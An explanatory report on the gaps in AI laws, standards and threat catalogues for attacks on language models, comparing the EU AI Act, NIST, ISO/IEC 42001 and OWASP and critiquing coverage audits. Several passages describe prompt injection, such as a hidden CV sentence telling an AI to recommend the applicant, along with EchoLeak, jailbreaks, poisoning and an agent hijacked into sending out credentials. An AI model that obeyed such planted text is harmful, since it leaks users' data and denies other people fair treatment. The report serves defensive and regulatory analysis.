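# Attacks on large language models that AI regulation and industry standards leave uncovered, and why the rules lag

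## The laws, standards and frameworks that deal with attacks on language models

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or tool commands in response to input. Companies build LLMs into customer-service chats, programming tools and office software, which creates security problems that older software did not have. An outsider can steer an LLM by putting a sentence in a document the model reads. Someone who tampers with its training data can change how it behaves months later. Someone who queries it often enough can learn information its owner meant to keep private.

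Governments and standards bodies have responded to attacks on language models with laws, technical standards, voluntary frameworks and published lists of attacks. Some attacks appear in no rule. Others appear only in non-binding documents or in laws whose duties start in 2027 or 2028. Finding the gaps requires knowing how attacks reach a model, which rules exist and whom they bind.

### How a deployed model works and where attacks enter

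For example, an employer might buy an AI recruitment assistant from a software vendor that has no model of its own. The vendor rents access to one from a large AI developer and pays for each unit of text the model reads or writes. When a recruiter asks for a shortlist of five people for a warehouse job, the vendor's software assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions to the model, followed by the recruiter's request (the user input) and the content the software has retrieved, here the applicants' CVs and the employer's hiring policy. The developer's servers, which handle many other customers' requests at the same time, run the model on this text and return an answer. The answer can include commands for tools such as a calendar or an email account, which the vendor's software carries out. A system in which an LLM plans steps and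 acts through tools in this way is an AI agent.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, hosts the AI Exchange, a guide to AI security that practitioners maintain jointly. Its *AI Security Overview* warns against reviewing "the AI" in a product as a single component. A company that rents a hosted model still has to secure its own prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and output handling, while the supplier secures the model and the servers.

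Each of these parts is open to its own kind of attack. A user can attempt a jailbreak in the text box, which is input that gets the model to break its provider's rules. An applicant can attempt indirect prompt injection by planting text in a CV so that the model reads it and follows the applicant's instructions. If the model controls tools, a successful injection can hijack the agent and let the attacker use its e-mail or file access. Evasion, an attack older than LLMs, alters an input just enough to make the model err, for instance so that a filter lets through content it should block.

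Poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with training data, stored documents or a pre-trained component so that the model misbehaves later. A confidentiality attack uses the model's answers to recover information such as the system prompt, pieces of the training data or enough of the model's behaviour to build a copy. On shared servers, a side channel such as response time or packet size can leak one customer's secrets. Service integrity means that the customer gets the model it contracted for and pays only for actual use, and the potential threat to it is the supplier.

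Terminology varies between documents. The European draft standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), uses "direct prompt injection" for crafted instructions that an attacker gives directly to the system, a definition broad enough to cover most jailbreaks. It also counts tampering with retrieved documents as data poisoning, although the model never trains on them.

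The EU AI Act divides the product differently again. The AI developer in the example is the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is a deployer, meaning a party that uses a system under its own authority. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent built on someone else's model as two regulated objects, each with its own duties. Those duties depend heavily on use. The recruitment assistant falls into the Act's strictest category short of a ban. A customer-service agent built on the same model, and open to the same injection, is mainly subject to transparency duties under the Act, unless it feeds into decisions such as those on credit or insurance.

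### Binding law

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency from a further group and sets no rules for the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in transport among the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and it lists several types of attack.

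That requirement does not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties apply to a system that is on the market before its date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer's recruitment assistant that went on sale in December 2026 would therefore have no binding cybersecurity duty under the AI Act at first, and might never have one if the vendor made no significant design changes.

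The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties, including risk management and protection of the model itself. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that its AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

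Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Meta is not on the list. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is relevant only to the few providers of systemic-risk models. The chapter's security commitment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

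A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software, with or without AI. It applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* overview, but its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Under those rules, as described in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity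 requirements.

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives detailed requirements for training data, model security and safeguards. The "T" marks it as recommended, but providers use it as a benchmark for the security assessment that the Measures require for services able to influence public opinion.

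### Standards, frameworks and catalogues

Unlike the laws, the standards and frameworks are voluntary, but the effect of following them varies considerably. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

Management frameworks, which tell an organisation how to manage AI risk, have no such effect. The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, although some states have passed laws on the most capable models. The best-known American document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It arranges the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and a companion profile for generative AI lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks to consider. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001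 sets out an AI management system, and auditors can certify companies against it.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), also known as EN 304 223, sets security requirements for AI that companies deploy. It comes from ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations. It does not cover systems that academics build purely for research, and it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, despite the "EN" in its number.

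Threat catalogues include NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy with definitions; MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems; and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, which ranks the most severe risks. The OWASP AI Exchange describes that Top 10 as a tool for quick awareness and as intentionally incomplete, so a vendor cannot prove that a product is secure by citing it.

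Catalogues can still influence law. Contributors to the OWASP AI Exchange supplied 70 pages to the European draft standard on AI cybersecurity and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. An attack listed in a catalogue can in this way become part of a standard, and then of a requirement that a regulator can enforce, if the drafters at each stage decide to keep it.

| Instrument | Issuer | Force | Whom it binds | Dates and status, December 2026 |
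|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU | Law | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Duties start 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU | Law | Model providers | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | Independent experts, with Commission endorsement | Voluntary | Signatories | Final text 10 July 2025 |
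| Cyber Resilience Act | EU | Law | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| EN 18286 (quality management) | CEN-CENELEC | Harmonised standard | Nobody; legal benefit for those who follow it | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 (AI cybersecurity) | CEN-CENELEC | Draft | Nobody | In development |
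| AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | NIST | Voluntary | Nobody | Version 1.0 January 2023, profile July 2024 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST | Catalogue | Nobody | 2025 edition, March 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary, open to certification | Nobody | First edition December 2023 |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Voluntary | Nobody | Final, version 2.1.1 |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | OWASP | Catalogue | Nobody | LLM list since 2023, agent list since December 2025 |
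| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit | Catalogue | Nobody | Online since 2021, with regular updates |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies | Law | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | China's national standards authorities | Recommended standard | Nobody directly | In effect since 1 November 2025 |

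### How a standard makes a legal duty checkable

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity, which an inspector cannot measure and a vendor cannot be sure of having met. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how EU product law makes such terms specific. The Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act, it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, including cybersecurity. A joint committee of experts called JTC 21 writes each draft, the national standards bodies collect comments on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then compares the text with the law and, if the two match, cites the standard in the Official Journal. An annex maps the legal requirements to the clauses of the standard.

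Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, once a standard is cited, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". An authority that disagrees must then prove that the system breaks the law. A vendor may ignore the standard, but it must then argue from the general words of the Act that its system complies.

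The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, fills in Article 15 with separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each family of attack the article lists. Another chapter sets out which events in a system's life call for a new test, how much the tester should assume the attacker knows, and what criteria a result has to meet. A third prescribes which records to keep. An inspector could then ask the recruitment vendor whether it had identified poisoning as a threat, which test it ran and whether the system passed, and could ask to see the file. However, where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation, so the inspector would sometimes be checking an argument instead of a test result.

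The draft has no legal effect yet. Its cover carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. The public enquiry in Germany ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Parliament's research service counted one harmonised standard under the Act, with the rest still in development, when it updated the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline on 21 October 2026.

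EN 18286 covers quality management and was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as translating legal requirements into verifiable processes, and cybersecurity is among its topics. But the standard governs how a company organises its work, so a vendor could follow it fully and still have no agreed way to show that its assistant withstands an instruction planted in a CV. An existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for EN 18286. The Commission asked for a new European standard because it found that the international standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires.

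As of October 2026, the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models and had instead pointed providers to the code of practice, which it regards as a comparable tool. However, according to the European Parliament timeline, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, but an authority that doubts this does not start with the burden of proving otherwise.

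## What it means for a rule to cover an attack, and how coverage has been measured

A rule can mention an attack without protecting anyone from it. Identifying gaps requires first deciding what counts as one attack and what a rule must do to cover it. Researchers who have measured coverage decided these points differently, so their results look contradictory.

### Vulnerabilities, classes and techniques

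*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of an LLM system that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger. An attack is an adversary's deliberate act.

A single vulnerability belongs to one product. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's e-mail and documents. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how one crafted e-mail could extract data through Copilot without any action by the user. Fixing Copilot does not protect other e-mail assistants with the same weakness.

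A vulnerability class is a group of flaws that share a cause, so that one kind of protection would address them all. Prompt injection is one such class. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that these flaws arise because the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved content all reach the model as one sequence of text, and nothing in current models enforces the boundaries between them. EchoLeak and an instruction planted in a CV both belong to this class.

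A technique is one way to exploit a class. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the attacker splits the injected text into fragments, whether an average user who saw it would recognise it, and whether it disrupts the user's original task. A rule that names the class also covers techniques that nobody has invented yet, which a list of techniques could not do.

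It is therefore important to distinguish new classes of attack from variants of old ones. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection methods, sets four conditions for adding a class. The method must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers. It must be impossible to restate as a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism. It must appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, and it must require a different defense.

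By these conditions, the methods most often proposed as new are variants of existing classes. Crescendo, for example, leads a model towards a forbidden answer over several turns, and counts as an existing class spread over a conversation. Character strings found by an optimisation program are the product of a search method, not a separate class. The three-source condition excludes one-off curiosities, but it also keeps out a new class until three sources have documented it, which is a problem for anyone who writes rules from the classification.

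It is harder to say whether prompt injection is itself new. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares the OWASP list of LLM risks with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of software weakness. It matches prompt injection with several old web flaws, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, and with CWE-1427, an entry specific to LLMs. Prompt injection does resemble SQL injection, since in both a system treats an outsider's text as a command.

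The protections differ, however, because a programmer can remove the flaw in a database by sending commands and the user's data separately, but a model doesn't allow that separation. If a class is a group of flaws that one kind of protection would address, prompt injection needs its own class. Otherwise, a vendor could meet a general duty to prevent "injection" by applying the database remedy, which does nothing about the sentence in the CV.

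The same overlap appears in real vulnerabilities. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied those in which an LLM takes part in the harmful chain of execution. Four older CWE categories for injection and code execution accounted for 65.9% of them but did not fully capture what the LLM contributed.

Attack names are a poor guide to whether a rule covers an attack. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found the names so inconsistent that it sorted vulnerabilities by the system component where they arise, merging 23 candidate categories into 13. Even common terms overlap. According to the lifecycle survey, jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. Establishing whether a law names prompt injection therefore requires checking whether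 its wording includes the cause of the attack, because searching for the term is not enough.

### The five tests

A rule's coverage of an attack is the extent to which it meets five conditions: it names the attack, requires protection against it, allows that protection to be verified, applies to the system concerned, and is already in force. Each unmet condition leaves a different gap that needs a different fix.

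A rule has a naming gap when nothing in it describes the attack, and a drafter can close the gap by adding a sentence. For example, according to Zhou and colleagues, NIST's profile for generative AI does not list resource abuse as a risk. Resource abuse includes requests that an attacker writes to make a model run as long as possible at someone else's expense.

A text has a requirement gap if it describes an attack but doesn't require anyone to protect against it. All threat catalogues have this gap by design, because they aren't binding. The gap closes only when a legislator, a regulator or a contract makes protection mandatory.

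A verification gap exists when a rule requires protection but no agreed test shows whether the protection works. Article 15 of the AI Act has this gap because the cybersecurity standard meant to support it is still a draft. Writing such a test for prompt injection is difficult. According to *The Devil is in the Context*, a system described simply as resistant to prompt injection may still be vulnerable to a kind that its defence was never built to stop, so a useful test has to specify which kinds it covers.

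A rule also has to specify what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks got past all twelve defences tested, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates near zero. An inspector who accepted those evaluations would have passed defences that fail against adaptive attacks.

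In a reach gap, the duty does not cover the system, party or stage of development concerned. For example, Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In a timing gap, the duty, or the standard behind it, exists or is planned but does not yet apply. Closing a reach gap requires a change in the law, while a timing gap closes with time unless the legislator postpones the date again.

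A rule can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. The result also depends on the attack, the product and the date, so a statement such as "the AI Act covers prompt injection" has no definite meaning unless the writer specifies the system and the date coverage begins.

### One hidden text in two systems

Suppose an applicant hides a sentence in a CV, invisible to human readers, that instructs any AI system to recommend the applicant. The employer's recruitment screener reads the CV and ranks it. Someone also sends a manager a message containing the same hidden sentence, and the manager's office e-mail assistant reads the message to summarize it. Both products run on the same model, and both attacks belong to the same class and use the same technique.

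Under the AI Act, recruitment screening is a high-risk use and an e-mail assistant usually is not. Article 15, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, lists four threats that a screening system would have to withstand: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs altered to make the model err ("adversarial examples") and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not listed separately, so Article 15 covers it only if "adversarial examples" includes hidden instructions. If it does, the system's provider must protect against them, but only from 2 December 2027, and no cited standard yet shows how to check this protection.

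Article 15 does not bind the e-mail assistant and will not bind it at any later date, so the article's wording makes no difference here. The nearest duty falls on the developer of the underlying model. If that model has systemic risk, Article 55 already requires the developer to carry out adversarial testing and ensure cybersecurity protection. This duty concerns the model that both products are built on. The vendor that connects the model to a mailbox and decides what it may do there has no duty under Article 55.

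The answers under ISO/IEC 42001 are the same for both products. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard differs from the AI Act because the Act governs an AI system based on its intended purpose, while the standard governs an organisation's management system. A company that adopts the standard produces a certificate, a statement of which controls it applies, and an audit trail. As with EN 18286, a customer could not learn from the certificate whether the product withstands the hidden sentence.

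OWASP also treats the two products alike in two lists, neither of which is binding on vendors. Its 2025 list for LLM applications includes prompt injection (LLM01) and excessive agency (LLM06), which is relevant to an assistant with more mailbox access than it needs. Its list for agents begins with goal hijacking and, according to the summary by Nguyen and colleagues, gives EchoLeak as a real example.

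| Test | AI Act: recruitment screener | AI Act: e-mail assistant | ISO/IEC 42001: both products | OWASP Top 10: both products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the attack | Only if "adversarial examples" includes it | Same wording, but it does not apply | No, general controls only | Yes |
| Requires protection | Yes, if the wording includes it | No | Requires a risk process, not a particular defence | No |
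| Allows verification | Not until a standard is ready | No duty to verify | Of the process, not of the defence | No |
| Reaches the system | Yes | Usually not | If the company adopts it | Relevant to both, binding on neither |
| Applies now | From 2 December 2027 | No date planned | Yes, voluntary | Yes, voluntary |

Only the AI Act distinguishes between the two products, and it does so by how they are used, not by what an attacker could achieve. In the screener, the sentence could deny other applicants a fair chance at a job, which is the kind of harm the high-risk category exists to prevent. In the assistant, a different sentence could make it send a company's private documents to an outsider, as EchoLeak showed. The less regulated product may well be the greater security risk. The distinction can also become unclear, for instance if the manager starts using the assistant to compare applications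 that arrive by e-mail.

### Seven groups of frameworks and six security goals

Zhou and colleagues published the broadest of the three audits in November 2026. They study LLMs as a cloud service and define six goals for such a service. Two are confidentiality goals, one covering the model and the application's secrets, such as system prompts, and the other covering user and training data. The third is behavioural integrity, which means that the model follows its provider's policy and gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's. The fourth is service integrity, which means that the customer gets the contracted model and a correct bill. Availability and cost together form the fifth goal, and the sixth is accountability, which includes tracing where a text came from.

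They then rated seven groups of frameworks and laws against each goal. A framework or law covers a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements for that goal. It partly covers the goal if it addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category. Otherwise it does not cover the goal.

The following table is based on their clause-by-clause explanation. "Addressed" means they cite a relevant provision but don't make clear whether it provides full coverage. A dash means they cite no clause for that goal, which is not the same as a "no".

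| Framework | Model and application secrets | User and training data | Behaviour | Service integrity | Availability and cost | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Cloud Security Alliance threat taxonomy and testing guide | – | – | – | Partly | Yes | Partly |
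| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | – | Addressed | Addressed | – | – | Addressed |

No framework fully covers service integrity. Those that address it at all deal only with tampered or third-party components. None requires that customers be able to check which model answered a request or how much text the provider billed for.

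On the other goals, the OWASP list has better ratings than the AI Act, although only the Act is legally binding. Under the rating rule, a list of concrete threats is enough for full coverage, even if it is voluntary. The AI Act has only partial ratings on the confidentiality goals and on behaviour because Articles 15 and 55 apply to a limited range of systems and models. Of the five tests, the audit mainly measures whether a framework names the attack. It also takes reach into account for the AI Act, but it does not lower the rating further even though Article 15 does not yet apply.

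The goals are also broad. Behavioural integrity includes jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoned training data and malicious fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further to remove its safeguards. A framework that deals with two of these well and ignores the others can still get a "yes". Article 15 lists poisoning explicitly and prompt injection at best implicitly, but its single rating of "partly" doesn't show the difference.

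Finally, the ratings depend on judgement. To check consistency, Zhou and colleagues had a second author independently classify 30 of the 120 research papers. That check did not cover the frameworks, so it does not show whether another reader would rate the same clauses the same way.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats to systems of several agents

Nguyen and colleagues measured coverage much more finely in a March 2026 response to a NIST request for information. They studied multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share memory, pass messages and delegate tasks to each other. They had a generative AI model propose threats from an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, and it produced about 1,700 candidates. The final list has 193 items in nine categories.

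Each of sixteen frameworks received a score on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific remedy. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scores at least 2.

The best result, 65.3%, went to OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a set of documents on agents that includes the agent Top 10. That is 126 of the 193 items, but only 28 of those have a score of 3. OWASP's guidance on the other 98 is moderate or indirect. A toolkit from the US Department of Defense and ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework by two authors at Amazon Web Services, both reached 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8% and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework 48.7%. The lowest result was 6.2%, for the responsible AI guidelines of the US Defense Innovation Unit. Neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 was among the sixteen.

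The same paper's abstract also states that "no reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category". Under the definition just given, this cannot be true. OWASP's 65.3% is an average over the nine categories, weighted by the number of items in each, so OWASP must reach at least 65.3% in one of them. OWASP also covers a majority of items in identity and provenance (knowing which agent sent what), where its average score is 2.16. Because no item can score above 3, at least 58% of the items in that category must score 2 or more.

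The statement appears to come from a different measure, the average score of all sixteen frameworks in each category. A figure caption in the paper sets 1.6 as the threshold at which "a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage". No category's average reaches that threshold. Memory poisoning comes closest, at 1.578, and non-determinism, meaning that the same input can lead an agent to different actions, is lowest at 1.231. These averages describe the frameworks as a group and do not show that each framework fails to cover most of every category.

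It is unreliable even as a statement about the group. If nine of the sixteen frameworks scored 2 on every item in a category and the other seven scored 1, a majority would provide coverage, but the average would be 1.56, which is below the threshold.

The list of threats also has weaknesses. The abstract mentions validation by domain experts, but the method section describes an initial review by one certified professional. The authors describe the items as plausible attack routes, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. Five items score 1 in all sixteen frameworks, one of which is a residual category, "other" trust exploitation risks, that a framework could hardly address specifically.

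The choice of items also affects the ranking. The AI model was asked to explain why each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, including those in the NIST framework and in NIST AI 100-2. Because this steered the list away from threats NIST had already dealt with, the NIST framework's 48.7% probably understates how much it offers for LLM systems in general.

Every item also counts equally, although the categories differ greatly in size. Injection has seven items, while data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 each. A framework that solved all seven injection problems and nothing else would have 3.6% coverage. The overall percentage is therefore almost useless for judging whether a framework covers the hidden sentence in the CV.

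### 136 concerns in three older documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, an audit published in February 2025, instead examined what could go wrong if an organisation followed a document exactly as written. It covered version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection toolkit of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. The audit is now mainly of historical interest because the work took place between May 2023 and May 2024, before the current rules on general-purpose models applied and before agents were in wide use.

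Five researchers read the documents line by line and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They found 136 such concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They agreed closely on what counted, with reliability values between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, with priority for the most serious. The researchers kept a checked concern only if at least three experts accepted it.

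Most of the concerns are about vague wording. Sixty of the 136 come from processes that a document does not define fully, and another 33 from ambiguous terms. For instance, the NIST framework mentions "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO toolkit suggests mapping how data flows through a system but does not require it. These are requirement and verification gaps more than attacks that the documents omit. Some of the incidents that the audit cites as examples, such as the use of an algorithm to predict British school grades in 2020, involved no attacker.

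The audit also reports a "compliance-security gap" of 69.23% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. Each figure is the percentage of concerns found in the document that are high-risk or worse, although the audit presents it as the share of serious risks that remain unaddressed. A document with only one concern would score 100% if that concern was high-risk.

The percentages also do not match the audit's counts. Dividing the number of high-risk concerns by the total gives about 63% for NIST, 61% for ALTAI and 63% for the ICO toolkit, so the apparent ranking disappears. Elsewhere, the paper gives 56.41% for NIST. The count of 136 is more trustworthy than the percentages.

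None of the three documents is a security standard, so it would be unfair to treat that count as a failure on their part. The ICO toolkit covers data protection, ALTAI is a checklist for ethical and trustworthy AI, and the NIST framework deals with AI risk of every kind. According to the audit, organisations use such documents as security guides even though security is peripheral to them. The count is also not unusual, since the 2020 study by Stevens and colleagues from which the audit adapted its method found 148 issues in three ordinary digital security standards.

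### Why the three results cannot be compared

All three audits assess the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, but their results cannot be converted into one another. Zhou and colleagues rate the framework and the generative AI profile together, as fully covering three goals, partly covering two and not covering one. Nguyen and colleagues give the framework 48.7% and score the profile separately. The 2025 audit finds 78 concerns in the framework.

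One reason is that the audits count different things. Zhou and colleagues count goals that a framework addresses, Nguyen and colleagues count threats for which it gives some guidance, and the 2025 audit counts flaws in the text. A long, detailed document has an advantage in the first two counts because it mentions more threats, but a disadvantage in the third because it contains more sentences that someone can object to.

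The percentages also have different denominators. OWASP's 65.3% is a share of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, while NIST's 69.23% is supposedly a share of the flaws that the auditors found in NIST's text. A high value is therefore good for OWASP but bad for NIST. The figure of 136 has no denominator, since nobody knows how many concerns a sound document of the same length would contain.

Audits with similar subjects can disagree for the same reason. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) rates frameworks "yes", "partial" or "no". For systems with several agents and tools, it gives MITRE ATLAS a "no" and Cisco's own framework a "yes". Nguyen and colleagues rank ATLAS first among sixteen frameworks for attacks that exploit trust between agents, with an average of 2.09 out of 3. Cisco has an obvious interest in the result, but the reviewers may also have differed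 on what counts as coverage. ATLAS lists many techniques that also work against groups of agents, and a reviewer can accept those as coverage or require guidance written for such groups.

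## Hidden instructions, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Prompt injection comes first on OWASP's list of LLM risks, but Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems, does not use the term. Lawmakers wrote the rule before AI agents came into wide use. Whether it covers hidden instructions, jailbreaks and hijacked agents depends on how broadly an inspector or a court reads a few phrases. Checking compliance is a harder problem, because attackers who adapt to a defence have usually beaten it.

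### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Before an LLM processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. In the recruitment assistant, the vendor's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV are all part of the same sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. The model has no separate channel for commands, and no component checks whether the person who wrote an instruction had the right to give it.

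Zhou and colleagues give the developer's instructions the highest privilege, followed by the user's instructions and then third-party content. A direct injection lets the user override the developer, and an indirect injection makes the model treat third-party content as instructions when it should only be data.

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. The instruction hierarchy teaches it to put the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. StruQ and SecAlign use reserved markers to separate instructions from data, and train the model to ignore any instructions in the data. These methods make the model less likely to follow instructions it should ignore, but they can't rule it out, because each new token still depends on the whole sequence.

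The wording of a sentence often doesn't show whether an assistant should act on it. If an e-mail says "please send me the sales figures by Friday", an assistant summarising the e-mail should report the request and not carry it out. But if a manager has told the assistant to handle routine requests, sending the figures may be correct. A filter that looks only at the words cannot tell the two cases apart, because the words are identical.

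Following hidden instructions is more serious when a model can use tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

### What Article 15(5) requires

Some papers, including the one by Nannini and colleagues, cite the cybersecurity duty as Article 15(4). In the official text on the European Commission's website, that duty is in paragraph 5, which deals with attacks. Paragraph 4 deals with robustness and applies even if there is no attacker. It requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from interaction with people or other systems.

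Its first sentence requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities. On a narrow reading, an unauthorised third party is someone with no right to use the system, such as a hacker. On a broad reading, it is anyone who does something to the system that they have no right to do.

The broad reading makes more sense. Applicants are allowed to submit a CV but not to give the screening system orders, so the narrow reading would exclude the most obvious attack on a recruitment system. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties, do not settle the point. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", while the European Commission's *Recital 77* repeats "unauthorised". Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), takes the broad view in a non-binding guide. It expects attacks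 from users, "legitimate or not", and from a company's own staff if their access exceeds their role.

"Outputs" should include what an agent does as well as what it writes, since the Act's definition of an AI system counts decisions that influence physical or virtual environments as outputs. Recital 76 also mentions attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", but the first sentence of paragraph 5 does not. The paragraph's later reference to confidentiality attacks therefore more clearly covers a leak that leaves the system's behaviour unchanged.

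*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act does not define "vulnerability". A vendor could argue that LLMs are built to follow instructions, so an LLM that follows one in a CV has no vulnerability. This argument is weak because the paragraph covers vulnerabilities of the system, not only of the model, and the vendor chose to give the model text from strangers and to use its ranking.

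The second sentence requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. The third requires measures against attacks on AI-specific vulnerabilities "where appropriate". That phrase could mean that a vendor may ignore attacks that cannot affect its product. It could also mean that a vendor may leave out immature measures, which would considerably weaken the duty for prompt injection, where no known measure is fully effective. The first sentence has no such qualification, although paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity.

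The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, defines a control as a measure meant to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack. The duty therefore includes limiting the damage of a successful injection as well as blocking injections.

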